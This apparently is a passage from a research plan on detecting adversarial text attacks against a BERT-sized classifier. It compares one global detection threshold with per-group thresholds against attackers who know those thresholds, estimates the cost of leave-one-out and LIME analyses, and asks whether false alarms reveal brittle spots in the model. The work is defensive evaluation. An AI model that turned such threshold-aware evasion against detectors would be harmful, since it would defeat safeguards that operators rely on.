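| One threshold and eight, against attacks disguised as each group | How much shelter a looser threshold gives |

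The last comparison needs attackers who know the thresholds and choose the group that favours them most. For every group, the results should give the share of attacks caught and the share of legitimate inputs flagged, along with the number of alarms per 100,000 inputs when attacks make up 0.1, 1 and 8 percent of traffic.

Leave-one-out would take about 31 million model calls for the 28,000 texts, assuming ten perturbed copies of each text and an average length of 100 words. That is manageable for a classifier the size of BERT. LIME at its default setting would take about 1.5 billion calls, so it would need a smaller sample.

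The same data would also show whether the false alarms are useful. If the classifier mislabels flagged benign texts much more often than unflagged ones, the alarms mark places where the model is brittle, and reviewing them could correct mistakes that no attacker caused. If the error rates are about the same, the detector is mostly reacting to how the text looks.
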